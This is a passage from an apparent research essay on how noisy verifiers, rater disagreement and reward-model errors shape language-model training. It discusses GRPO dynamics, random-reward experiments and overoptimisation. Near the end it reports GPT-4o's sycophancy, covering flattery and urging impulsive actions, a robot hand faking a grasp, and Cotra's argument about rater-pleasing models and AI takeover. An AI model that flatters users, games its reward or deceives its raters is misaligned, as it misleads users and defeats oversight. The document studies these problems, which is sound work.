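For GRPO, the fitness of a mode is proportional to $p_i(A_i - \bar A)$, where $A_i$ is the mode's average advantage and $\bar A$ the average over all modes.

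The competition between right and wrong answers reduces to a single equation. Let $w$ be the probability of a wrong answer. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, a correct response has an advantage that is on average $J/\sigma$ higher than that of a wrong one. With one correct mode and one wrong mode,

$$\dot w = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

One factor of $w(1-w)$ comes from the policy gradient, as in the two-motivation model, and the other comes from converting a change in the parameter into a change in probability. With several modes on each side, the right-hand side is also multiplied by a positive factor that depends on how concentrated the modes are.

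Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. At $J = 0$ the verifier passes right and wrong answers equally often, and only chance moves the policy. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ is positive, errors change the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome.

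They estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps, whereas the detection threshold rises fourfold. Their figure is lower because their equation describes averages without sampling noise, so halving the push only doubles the time. The fourfold figure is more relevant to a small gap between two motivations, because chance is the main obstacle there.

The equation also predicts that, late in training, $w$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only $1/t$ with them, where $t$ is the number of training steps. False negatives slow the decline because they keep the rewards varying even when every answer is correct, and GRPO divides by that variation.

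Correct modes all earn the same average reward, but GRPO can favour whichever one the starting model already produces most. If one mode accounts for 60% of the correct responses and another for 40%, the first has the higher fitness, because fitness includes $p_i$, and it grows until it displaces the other. In ordinary replicator dynamics, where fitness does not depend on how common a type is, the two would stay at 60% and 40%. Wrong modes become more evenly spread, because the most common ones shrink fastest.

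### The coding experiments

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and randomly flipped the unit-test verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

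| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive, barely changed when $J$ was zero, and collapsed when $J$ was only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing models may have written longer responses that hit the length limit and received no reward, which added to the false negatives.

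The claim about fate is less certain. When training stopped, the noisy runs with positive $J$ were still 2.2 to 6.2 points below the clean run. Their accuracy was rising, which is consistent with eventual recovery, but Rad and colleagues do not say where longer runs would have ended.

The two runs with $J = 0.3$ also show that $J$ alone does not determine the speed, since false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this result to the late-training rates, but by those rates the run without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The factor $J/\sigma$ early in training is a better explanation. At a pass rate of 12.8%, it gives the run with only false negatives about 52% of the clean speed and the run with only false positives about 23%. This explanation is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard. It also gives the run with $J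 = 0.7$ a starting speed of 52%, yet that run finished well ahead of both runs with $J = 0.3$.

### Errors in single responses and in whole groups

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses at similar values of $J$. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and rewarded each program with the share of three unit tests it passed. In their main experiments, each error inverted every test result for the whole group of responses to a prompt, so inverting a share $e$ of the groups gives $J = 1-2e$.

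Late in training, the average reward on validation problems was 0.890 without errors. It stayed within 0.01 of that at every error rate tested up to 20%, and was 0.02 lower at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4. It fell substantially at 40% and above. With 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than the differences at error rates up to 30%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018. Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold for tolerable error.

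Part of this robustness comes from the format penalty, which had no added errors. A response without a properly marked code block always received −0.25, so the model could learn the format even from groups with inverted test results. The model began at 0.487, and early responses often ran out of space, so better formatting may account for some of the improvement.

Errors also do less harm when they invert all the rewards in a group together. Such an inversion replaces each advantage $A_i$ with $-A_i$, changing only its sign, so if it happens with probability $e$, the average advantage is $(1-2e)A_i$. Groups with equal scores still contribute nothing. Errors in single responses, however, create differences within groups that had none. If all eight responses in a group are correct and each has a 10% chance of being marked as a failure, 57% of such groups contain at least one false failure.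 When there is exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.6 and penalises whatever it contains.

The measurements fit this account. The final reward was 0.884 without errors. With 10% errors, it was 0.883 when errors inverted whole groups, 0.863 when they inverted single responses, and 0.852 when they inverted single test results. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with the last two kinds, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives. In their set-up, swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of test-based advantages unchanged, so those runs cannot show which kind of error does more harm.

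Real errors probably fall between the two extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

The effect of these errors also depends on the starting model. Lv and colleagues, also in that survey, inverted the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, even though $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

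### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the error rates, they can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{1-f-m},$$

which on average equals the reward that the response should have received. With $f = 0.2$ and $m = 0.3$, a pass becomes 1.6 and a failure −0.4.

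This restores the gap to 0.01 but also doubles the standard deviation, from about 0.5 to about 1, so detecting the gap still takes 39,600 responses. The correction removes a distortion in the size of the reward but cannot recover the information the errors destroyed. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction's rescaling, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values in place of GRPO's advantages.

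Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives an accepted response the weight $m$ and a rejected one the weight $m-1$. A response that should pass then has an average weight of

$$(1-m)\,m + m\,(m-1) = 0,$$

and a response that should fail has an average weight of $fm + (1-f)(m-1) = -J$. The expected update is therefore $J$ times the true policy gradient, and points in the right direction.

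These weights equal the noisy reward minus a constant baseline of $1-m$, so plain REINFORCE already has the right expected direction under random error. Some of the method's advantage over uncorrected GRPO may therefore come from avoiding GRPO's normalisation rather than from using the error rate.

With random errors at $f = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, both corrections brought most models close to the results of clean training. For a real rule-based checker, Cai and colleagues estimated $m$ during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Forward correction then raised each of four models' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the checker alone.

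They also tried errors that depended on the format of the answer. The false-positive rate was always 0.2, but the false-negative rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, so $J$ was 0.75 or 0.35. Uncorrected training lowered the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the corrections, accuracy rose to between 31% and 32%. The result shows that a positive $J$ does not guarantee progress when errors have a pattern. It does not contradict the replicator theory, because these errors were not purely random and each response to a given problem always received the same verdict.

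Neither correction works for every pattern of errors. In a study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Forward correction did not help, even when it used the true error rates.

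### When a delay becomes a loss

In a run of fixed length, a delay can leave training unfinished. With $J = 0.5$, the smallest gap that the hypothetical run of 8.2 million responses can detect doubles. If B produces one response in a thousand, that gap rises from 0.0055 to 0.011, so the run can no longer detect a gap of 0.01 in B's favour. Restoring the old limit would take a run four times as long.

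A KL penalty makes the loss permanent. In the two-motivation model with random error, $z$ can move only $J\Delta/\beta$ instead of $\Delta/\beta$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.04$, B's share stops at 53% instead of 56% when $J$ is 0.5, however long training continues. Rad and colleagues derive the same effect for reasoning modes. Under a penalty, the share of wrong answers settles above zero but below its value in the reference model.

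At a high learning rate, random error can cause a gradient bandit to commit to the worse option, as well as delay its learning. The error lowers the learning rate at which this risk begins from roughly $\Delta/\sigma^2$ to $J\Delta/\sigma^2$, so a rate that was safe with clean rewards may no longer be safe.

These conditions help reconcile results that seem to conflict. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that that team trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without the usual clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

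Noisy rewards can also damage abilities that training does not target. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Cai's experiments, uncorrected noise reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. The theory of $J$ does not cover such losses because it describes only the task that earns the reward.

### Rewards with no information

At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about correctness. In the simplest case, a coin toss sets the reward for each response. Advantages are then symmetric around zero, so without clipping the expected update is zero, and one would expect accuracy to drift or decline.

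In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. The clipping rule stops reinforcing a token once its probability exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ times its value when the model wrote the response. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one that started at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Training can therefore raise the probability of already likely tokens by a larger amount. On this account, training amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to suit the problems.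 Clipping can have this effect only when training makes several updates on the same batch, because no probability has changed before the first update.

Test contamination is a rival explanation. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that the benchmark was in Qwen's pre-training data, so random rewards may only have helped it recall answers. On an uncontaminated benchmark, they found stable gains only with correct rewards.

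Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They derive bounds on the bias from clipping and argue that it is too small to act as a useful learning signal. Clipping mainly makes the policy more deterministic, which does not by itself guarantee better answers. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math cannot explain. They instead attribute the gains to the strength of the model. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so training on random rewards does it less harm and is more likely to improve it.

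Researchers disagree about whether the gains from random rewards are real. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation. When Oertell and colleagues trained models with random rewards, performance did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models.

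### The same random rewards, different models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the starting model from that of its responses. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pre-training and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a more selective mixture. They trained each version on responses that the two had generated in advance, with identical random rewards. The test problems were synthetic, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation. They ran each combination 16 times, for 500 updates each.

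| Author of the responses | Model in training | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from exactly the same responses and rewards. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was therefore the same for both versions and cannot explain the difference. This counts against model strength as a complete explanation, at least if stronger models are supposed to gain more because their responses are better.

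The averages are better evidence than the best runs. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points and accounts for 4.2 points of its row's 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. When the later version learned from its own responses, the 15 runs other than the best one still gained almost 12 points on average, so the improvement did not depend on a single run.

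The prompt also affected the results. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and again rewarded responses at random. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a version of the model that started at 20.5% accuracy reached up to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The instruction contains no answers, but it seems to elicit habits of mathematical reasoning that random updates can sometimes strengthen.

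### What decides the outcome when reward does not

The disputed explanations differ on the mechanism, but most of them attribute the gains to something the model already had before training, whether a style of reasoning, a memorised test or a skill it rarely used. The algorithm then affects which of these tendencies grow. Clipping leaves likely tokens more room to gain probability, GRPO favours the most common of several equally rewarded modes, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. Some outcomes are therefore more likely than others even when there is slack in the reward.

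These experiments measured accuracy or tracked reasoning modes, and none measured motivations. A motivation may affect many kinds of response at once, so it need not behave like a single way of solving a problem. The two-motivation model gives only a rough idea of how much the starting point could matter. Suppose coin tosses with a standard deviation of 0.5 replace the reward, and the learning rate is 0.01 per response. If the motivations start out equally common, one of them reaches a 95% share after about 2 million responses on average, and chance determines which. If B starts at one response in a thousand, random steps need about 40 million responses to move $z$ by one unit, and a one-unit rise would bring B's share only to about 0.3%. A run of 8.2 million responses would almost certainly end with A still dominant, even though the reward never favoured it.

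## Rater disagreement and the errors of learned reward models

Researchers can usually check a verifier's output against a known answer. But when people compare two responses to an open-ended request, researchers can often check only whether someone else, or the same person on another day, would make the same choice. Developers train reward models on these choices, and this training changes how the raters' mistakes affect the policy.

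### How often raters agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the people who labelled its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports average agreement of about 63%. Anthropic had chosen its crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the AI and had not filtered them for agreement. Random clicking would produce 50% agreement on a choice between two responses.

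Later figures cover a similar range. *HREF* (2024) reports 67% agreement among 16 raters who had passed a qualification test. Agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across the 11 types of task. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement among people on 300 pairs of responses, and over 90% among AI annotators.

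Written criteria may reduce rater disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave a small group of PhD students an explicit criterion for each comparison and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It also discarded 15% of its samples because the students could not agree on them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked 468 crowdworkers to rate 900 responses and found an alpha of 0.320 between each rater and the average of the others. The tasks differ too much to show a trend over time.

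A simple model converts agreement into an error rate. If every pair has one better response and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$, two raters agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

An error rate of 20% gives 68% agreement. InstructGPT's 72.6% corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, and Anthropic's 63% to about 24%. The model depends on the doubtful assumptions that all pairs are equally hard and that one response in each pair is always better.

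### Carelessness, weak preferences and different values

Asking the same people twice is one way to test those assumptions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

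Differences in values between people cannot explain why a person disagrees with their own earlier choice. The 68% rate of self-agreement is no higher than the agreement between different people in several of the other studies, so unstable judgements alone could explain much of the disagreement in those studies. This evidence is weak, because 75 comparisons give a margin of error of about 11 points either way and the other studies used different tasks.

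Careful raters can still give unstable judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stable preferences from weak ones that people partly construct while answering, and from answers with no preference behind them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that raters may disagree because a request is ambiguous or because they hold different values. It also cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

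The cause of a disagreement determines what developers can do about it. In the coding example, raters might compare Model A's response, which follows the instructions but fails an incorrect test, with Model B's, which passes. If 60% of raters care most about passing tests and 40% about following instructions, B's response wins 60% of comparisons even if every rater is careful. A reward model trained on the pooled choices will favour B, and a policy that maximises its score will give all users the behaviour that the majority wanted. Random clicking by careless raters, by contrast, moves a 60% majority towards 50% but never below it, so developers can eventually learn which response most raters prefer by collecting more labels.

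### How flipped labels shrink score differences

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The difference between the scores is therefore the log-odds of the preference, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. As Lambert explains, developers usually take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train the model to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

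If a share $e$ of the labels flips at random, a preference that should appear with probability $P$ appears with probability

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P.$$

With 20% flips, a 90% preference appears as 74%, and the gap in log-odds falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

| Preference without flips | Score gap | Preference with 20% flips | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
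| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Randomly flipping 20% of preference labels keeps the order of the responses but compresses large gaps more than small ones. No gap can exceed 1.39, the log-odds of an 80% preference. The compressed gaps also don't add up. If response 1 beats response 2 by 2.20, and response 2 beats response 3 by the same amount, each of those gaps shrinks to 1.05 in the flipped data. The gap between responses 1 and 3 should then be 2.10, but it is only 1.34. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so the reward model can only approximate them.

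Real mistakes are probably more common on close pairs, and the retest figures for "much better" and "slightly better" fit this pattern. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates it by making the chance of a correct label $1/(1+e^{-\beta|\Delta r|})$, where $\Delta r$ is the true score difference and $\beta$ here measures annotation quality. At $\beta = 0$ the labels are random, and as $\beta$ grows they become perfect. This kind of noise multiplies every score gap by the same factor, so the gaps still add up, but it leaves the least information about close pairs. If two motivations differ only slightly in how much raters like their responses, most of the relevant labels will be close to random.

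### From label noise to a fixed error

With unlimited labels, random flips would only compress the scores. Developers have a limited number, so a reward model also picks up some of the accidents in its data. Its score can be written as

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the score that unlimited labels would have produced and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Before the reward model's training, $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable, because it depends on which pairs the raters saw and which labels they got wrong. After training, the network's weights normally stay fixed, and so does $\varepsilon$. If the policy writes the same response a thousand times, it receives the same score with the same error a thousand times. Sampling more responses makes the estimate of $\hat r$ more precise but brings it no closer to $r$.

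The error also follows patterns that a policy can learn to exploit, because the network generalizes from flipped labels instead of storing each one separately. If responses with bullet points happened to win a few comparisons that they should have lost, the network may give a small bonus to bullet points everywhere. Label noise that was random when raters produced it then becomes a systematic error. Similarly, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format.

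Rater disagreement could lead a reward model to favour the wrong one of two motivations. Suppose Models A and B have different motivations, and careful raters would prefer B's responses 51% of the time, a score gap of 0.04. If 20% of the preference labels are flipped, the gap shrinks to 0.024. A reward model that estimates this gap from $M$ comparisons between the two models' responses has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{M}$, or 0.063 for 1,000 comparisons. About 35% of reward models trained on 1,000 such comparisons would therefore wrongly favour A.

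The policy's training run is sensitive enough to respond to such errors. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the motivations are equally common, the hypothetical run of 8.2 million responses can detect a gap of 0.0007. An accidental gap of 0.063 is 90 times as large. Reducing the chance of a wrong sign to about 2% would take about 28,000 labelled comparisons, and extra policy samples could not replace them. Real reward models learn many features at once, so these figures are only a guide.

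The result resembles slack across many reward models, because the motivation each one favours is a matter of chance. Within a single run there may be very little slack, because training pushes hard in a direction that was set by chance before the run began.

If a fresh rater judged each response, with an independent 20% chance of being wrong each time, the errors would average out, although the reward gap would shrink to 60% of its size and the policy would need about 2.8 times as many responses. But developers use a reward model to avoid asking people about every response, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) points out.

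An AI judge that samples its verdict falls between these cases. If it passes a response 70% of the time, repeated sampling averages out the variation around 70%. But if the response deserves to pass only 50% of the time, the 20-point difference is a fixed error. The high agreement among AI annotators in *TaP* is therefore only partly reassuring, because models can also agree by making the same mistakes.

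### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy trained against a fixed reward model keeps raising its score after the quality of its responses has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

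The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). The peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks came later and were higher.

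The labels in this experiment contained no noise, because the gold model always chose the response it scored higher. Limited data and capacity were enough to produce harmful errors. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially.

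Gao and colleagues also explain why scattered errors are less dangerous than patterned ones. If true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$ both follow normal distributions with mean zero, a response with proxy score $\hat x$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is error. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so such errors cannot make the gold score fall. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

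Coste and colleagues repeated the design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels. Under the simple model of independent errors, that corresponds to 62.5% agreement between raters, near the bottom of the published range. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each response either by the lowest of the five scores or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, which generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, these conservative scores prevented overoptimisation. The ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning with flipped labels, a single reward model avoided overoptimisation only with a KL coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The conservative scores needed a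 coefficient of only 0.01.

The problem also occurs in methods that adjust the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for $R(d)$ describes these methods well too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, true quality has standard deviation $\sigma$, each prompt makes a share $p$ of all possible responses relevant, and the policy may move a KL distance of at most $K$ from its starting point. With $M$ comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most

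$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If $pM$ is 1,000, moving more than about 7.6 units of KL cannot raise the bound. Raising $pM$ to a million extends the useful distance only to 14.5 units and increases the maximum gain by 38%, so adding labels is an inefficient way to correct a reward model.

Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. In the noisy version, which set each label once before training, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The highest true quality reached still grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though the fit was slightly looser than without noise. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train policies, so the law remains untested for trained policies.

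Developers can also periodically collect labels on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model, which replaces the old model's fixed error. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run of distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$ if the constants stay the same from round to round. The gain comes from reducing the patterned errors that make quality fall, while the loss from scattered errors stays the same.

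### Reward models that differ by chance

If accidents of training shape a reward model's errors, models that differ only in their random seeds should make different errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pre-training five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuning each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On two preference tasks, summarisation and helpful dialogue, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models with different pre-training seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

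Reward models with other pre-training seeds also gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than the model that had chosen them, so the models' different choices may matter even if the 16 responses were similar. On the summarisation task, the reward models' rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy, as one would expect if the policy was moving towards responses that its own reward model overrated.

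*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found large differences in scores even among ten output layers trained on top of the same frozen language model. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4. Some of that variation may be harmless, because adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change any Bradley-Terry preference.

Averaging reward models trained from different seeds removes only the part of the error that differs between them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. For example, all the reward models for summary quality overrated long summaries, and all those for factual accuracy overrated short ones. An ensemble can therefore protect against a motivation that only one reward model favours, but not against one favoured because of errors that the raters share or that the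 training method introduces into every model. None of these experiments measured motivations directly.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also create slack without ranking any response wrongly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the current policy's responses to the same prompt. This is separate from the variance of gradient estimates. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, shifting probability between them hardly changes the expected reward, so the gradient is small.

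The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. This result assumes exact gradients, so the delay does not come from sampling noise. In a simplified setting, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

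The main experiment trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and used another reward model as the true standard. It compared five learned reward models, the true standard, and a flattened version of the standard that kept the ranking but reduced the differences between scores, with all rewards on the same overall scale. The flattened version was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. One learned model ranked 66% of the policy's own responses correctly and had a variance of 0.63. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned model raised true quality faster than training on the true standard, whose variance was 0.26.

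The advantage did not last with longer training, as true quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. A short run can therefore leave slack because the scores vary too little, while a long run gives the policy time to exploit their errors. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges both small score differences within a group and the fixed errors in them.

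The same reward model can also give similar scores to one policy's outputs and widely varying scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models depended on the language model being trained. So a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor predictor of how much slack it will leave in a particular run.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Consistent rater preferences affected a deployed model at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28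 April.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

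An invented example shows how a change in weights could have this effect. If the primary signal favours candid responses by 0.02 and user ratings favour agreeable ones by 0.05, training favours candour when ratings make up less than about 29% of the total reward, and agreement when they make up more. Collecting more ratings would only make the result more certain, because the preference for agreement is not random error.

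The checks before release missed the problem partly because some had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI reports that the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it and that offline evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation used to approve the release specifically measured sycophancy.

Differences in what people want may have contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the case, notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality can't suit all of them. But some of the behaviour, such as encouraging impulsive decisions, could be bad for the users who rated it highly. The case doesn't show what motivated the model, because a simple habit of agreeing would have produced the same behaviour as an effort to work out what users would reward.

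### Cotra's argument about rater mistakes

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, argues that consistent mistakes by raters would favour a model that works out what raters will reward over an honest one. She considers a powerful model that developers train on many tasks using human feedback. Sometimes the raters hold false beliefs or reward work that only looks good. The honest model loses reward in those cases, while the model that predicts the raters' judgments does not. Both do equally well when the raters judge correctly, so training favours predicting the raters overall.

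Gao and colleagues mention a simple example of such a mistake, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Their experiments exclude such errors because the gold model's labels count as correct by definition.

Careless raters reduce the advantage but don't remove it. If raters share a false belief that matters on 5% of prompts, and 80% of them prefer the response that confirms it, the score gap on those prompts is 1.39, which averages 0.07 over all prompts. If 20% of the labels also flip at random, the average falls to 0.04. That is still far more than the gap needed to distinguish two equally common motivations in the hypothetical run.

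The argument mainly concerns behaviour, so it is compatible with the objection that reinforcing whatever preceded a high score need not produce a model that values the score. A model might tailor its answers to the rater because it cares about reward, or because it wants something else and sees high reward as a means to it. Even if the argument is right, it does not establish which motivation training would produce.

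Another reply is that developers can find the mistakes and correct them. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra writes that she would expect an AI takeover eventually even if developers tested for unintended behaviour and modified training to eliminate it. She does not think a takeover is inevitable, because developers might switch to a different strategy. Corrections reduce the reward gap, but they fix only the mistakes that someone notices, and a model can exploit the rest without detection. How much this matters depends on how many mistakes remain and how much reward a model can gain from them.

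A model might also learn a separate habit for each mistake in the feedback, such as satisfying wrong tests in the coding example, which would remove much of the advantage of trying to please the rater. Cotra's argument is stronger when tasks are so varied that new mistakes keep appearing, because separate habits do not help with mistakes that were absent from training.

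## Limited exploration

Reinforcement learning compares only responses that the policy writes. Cotra argues that rater mistakes can favour motivation B, but they can do so only if the model sometimes writes a response that exploits them. If it never does, no update reinforces the behaviour, however much reward it would have earned.

The factor $p(1-p)$ in the two-motivation model expresses this dependence, because it is zero when B is absent. If B drives one response in a billion, the hypothetical run of 8.2 million responses has less than a 1% chance of containing a response driven by B.

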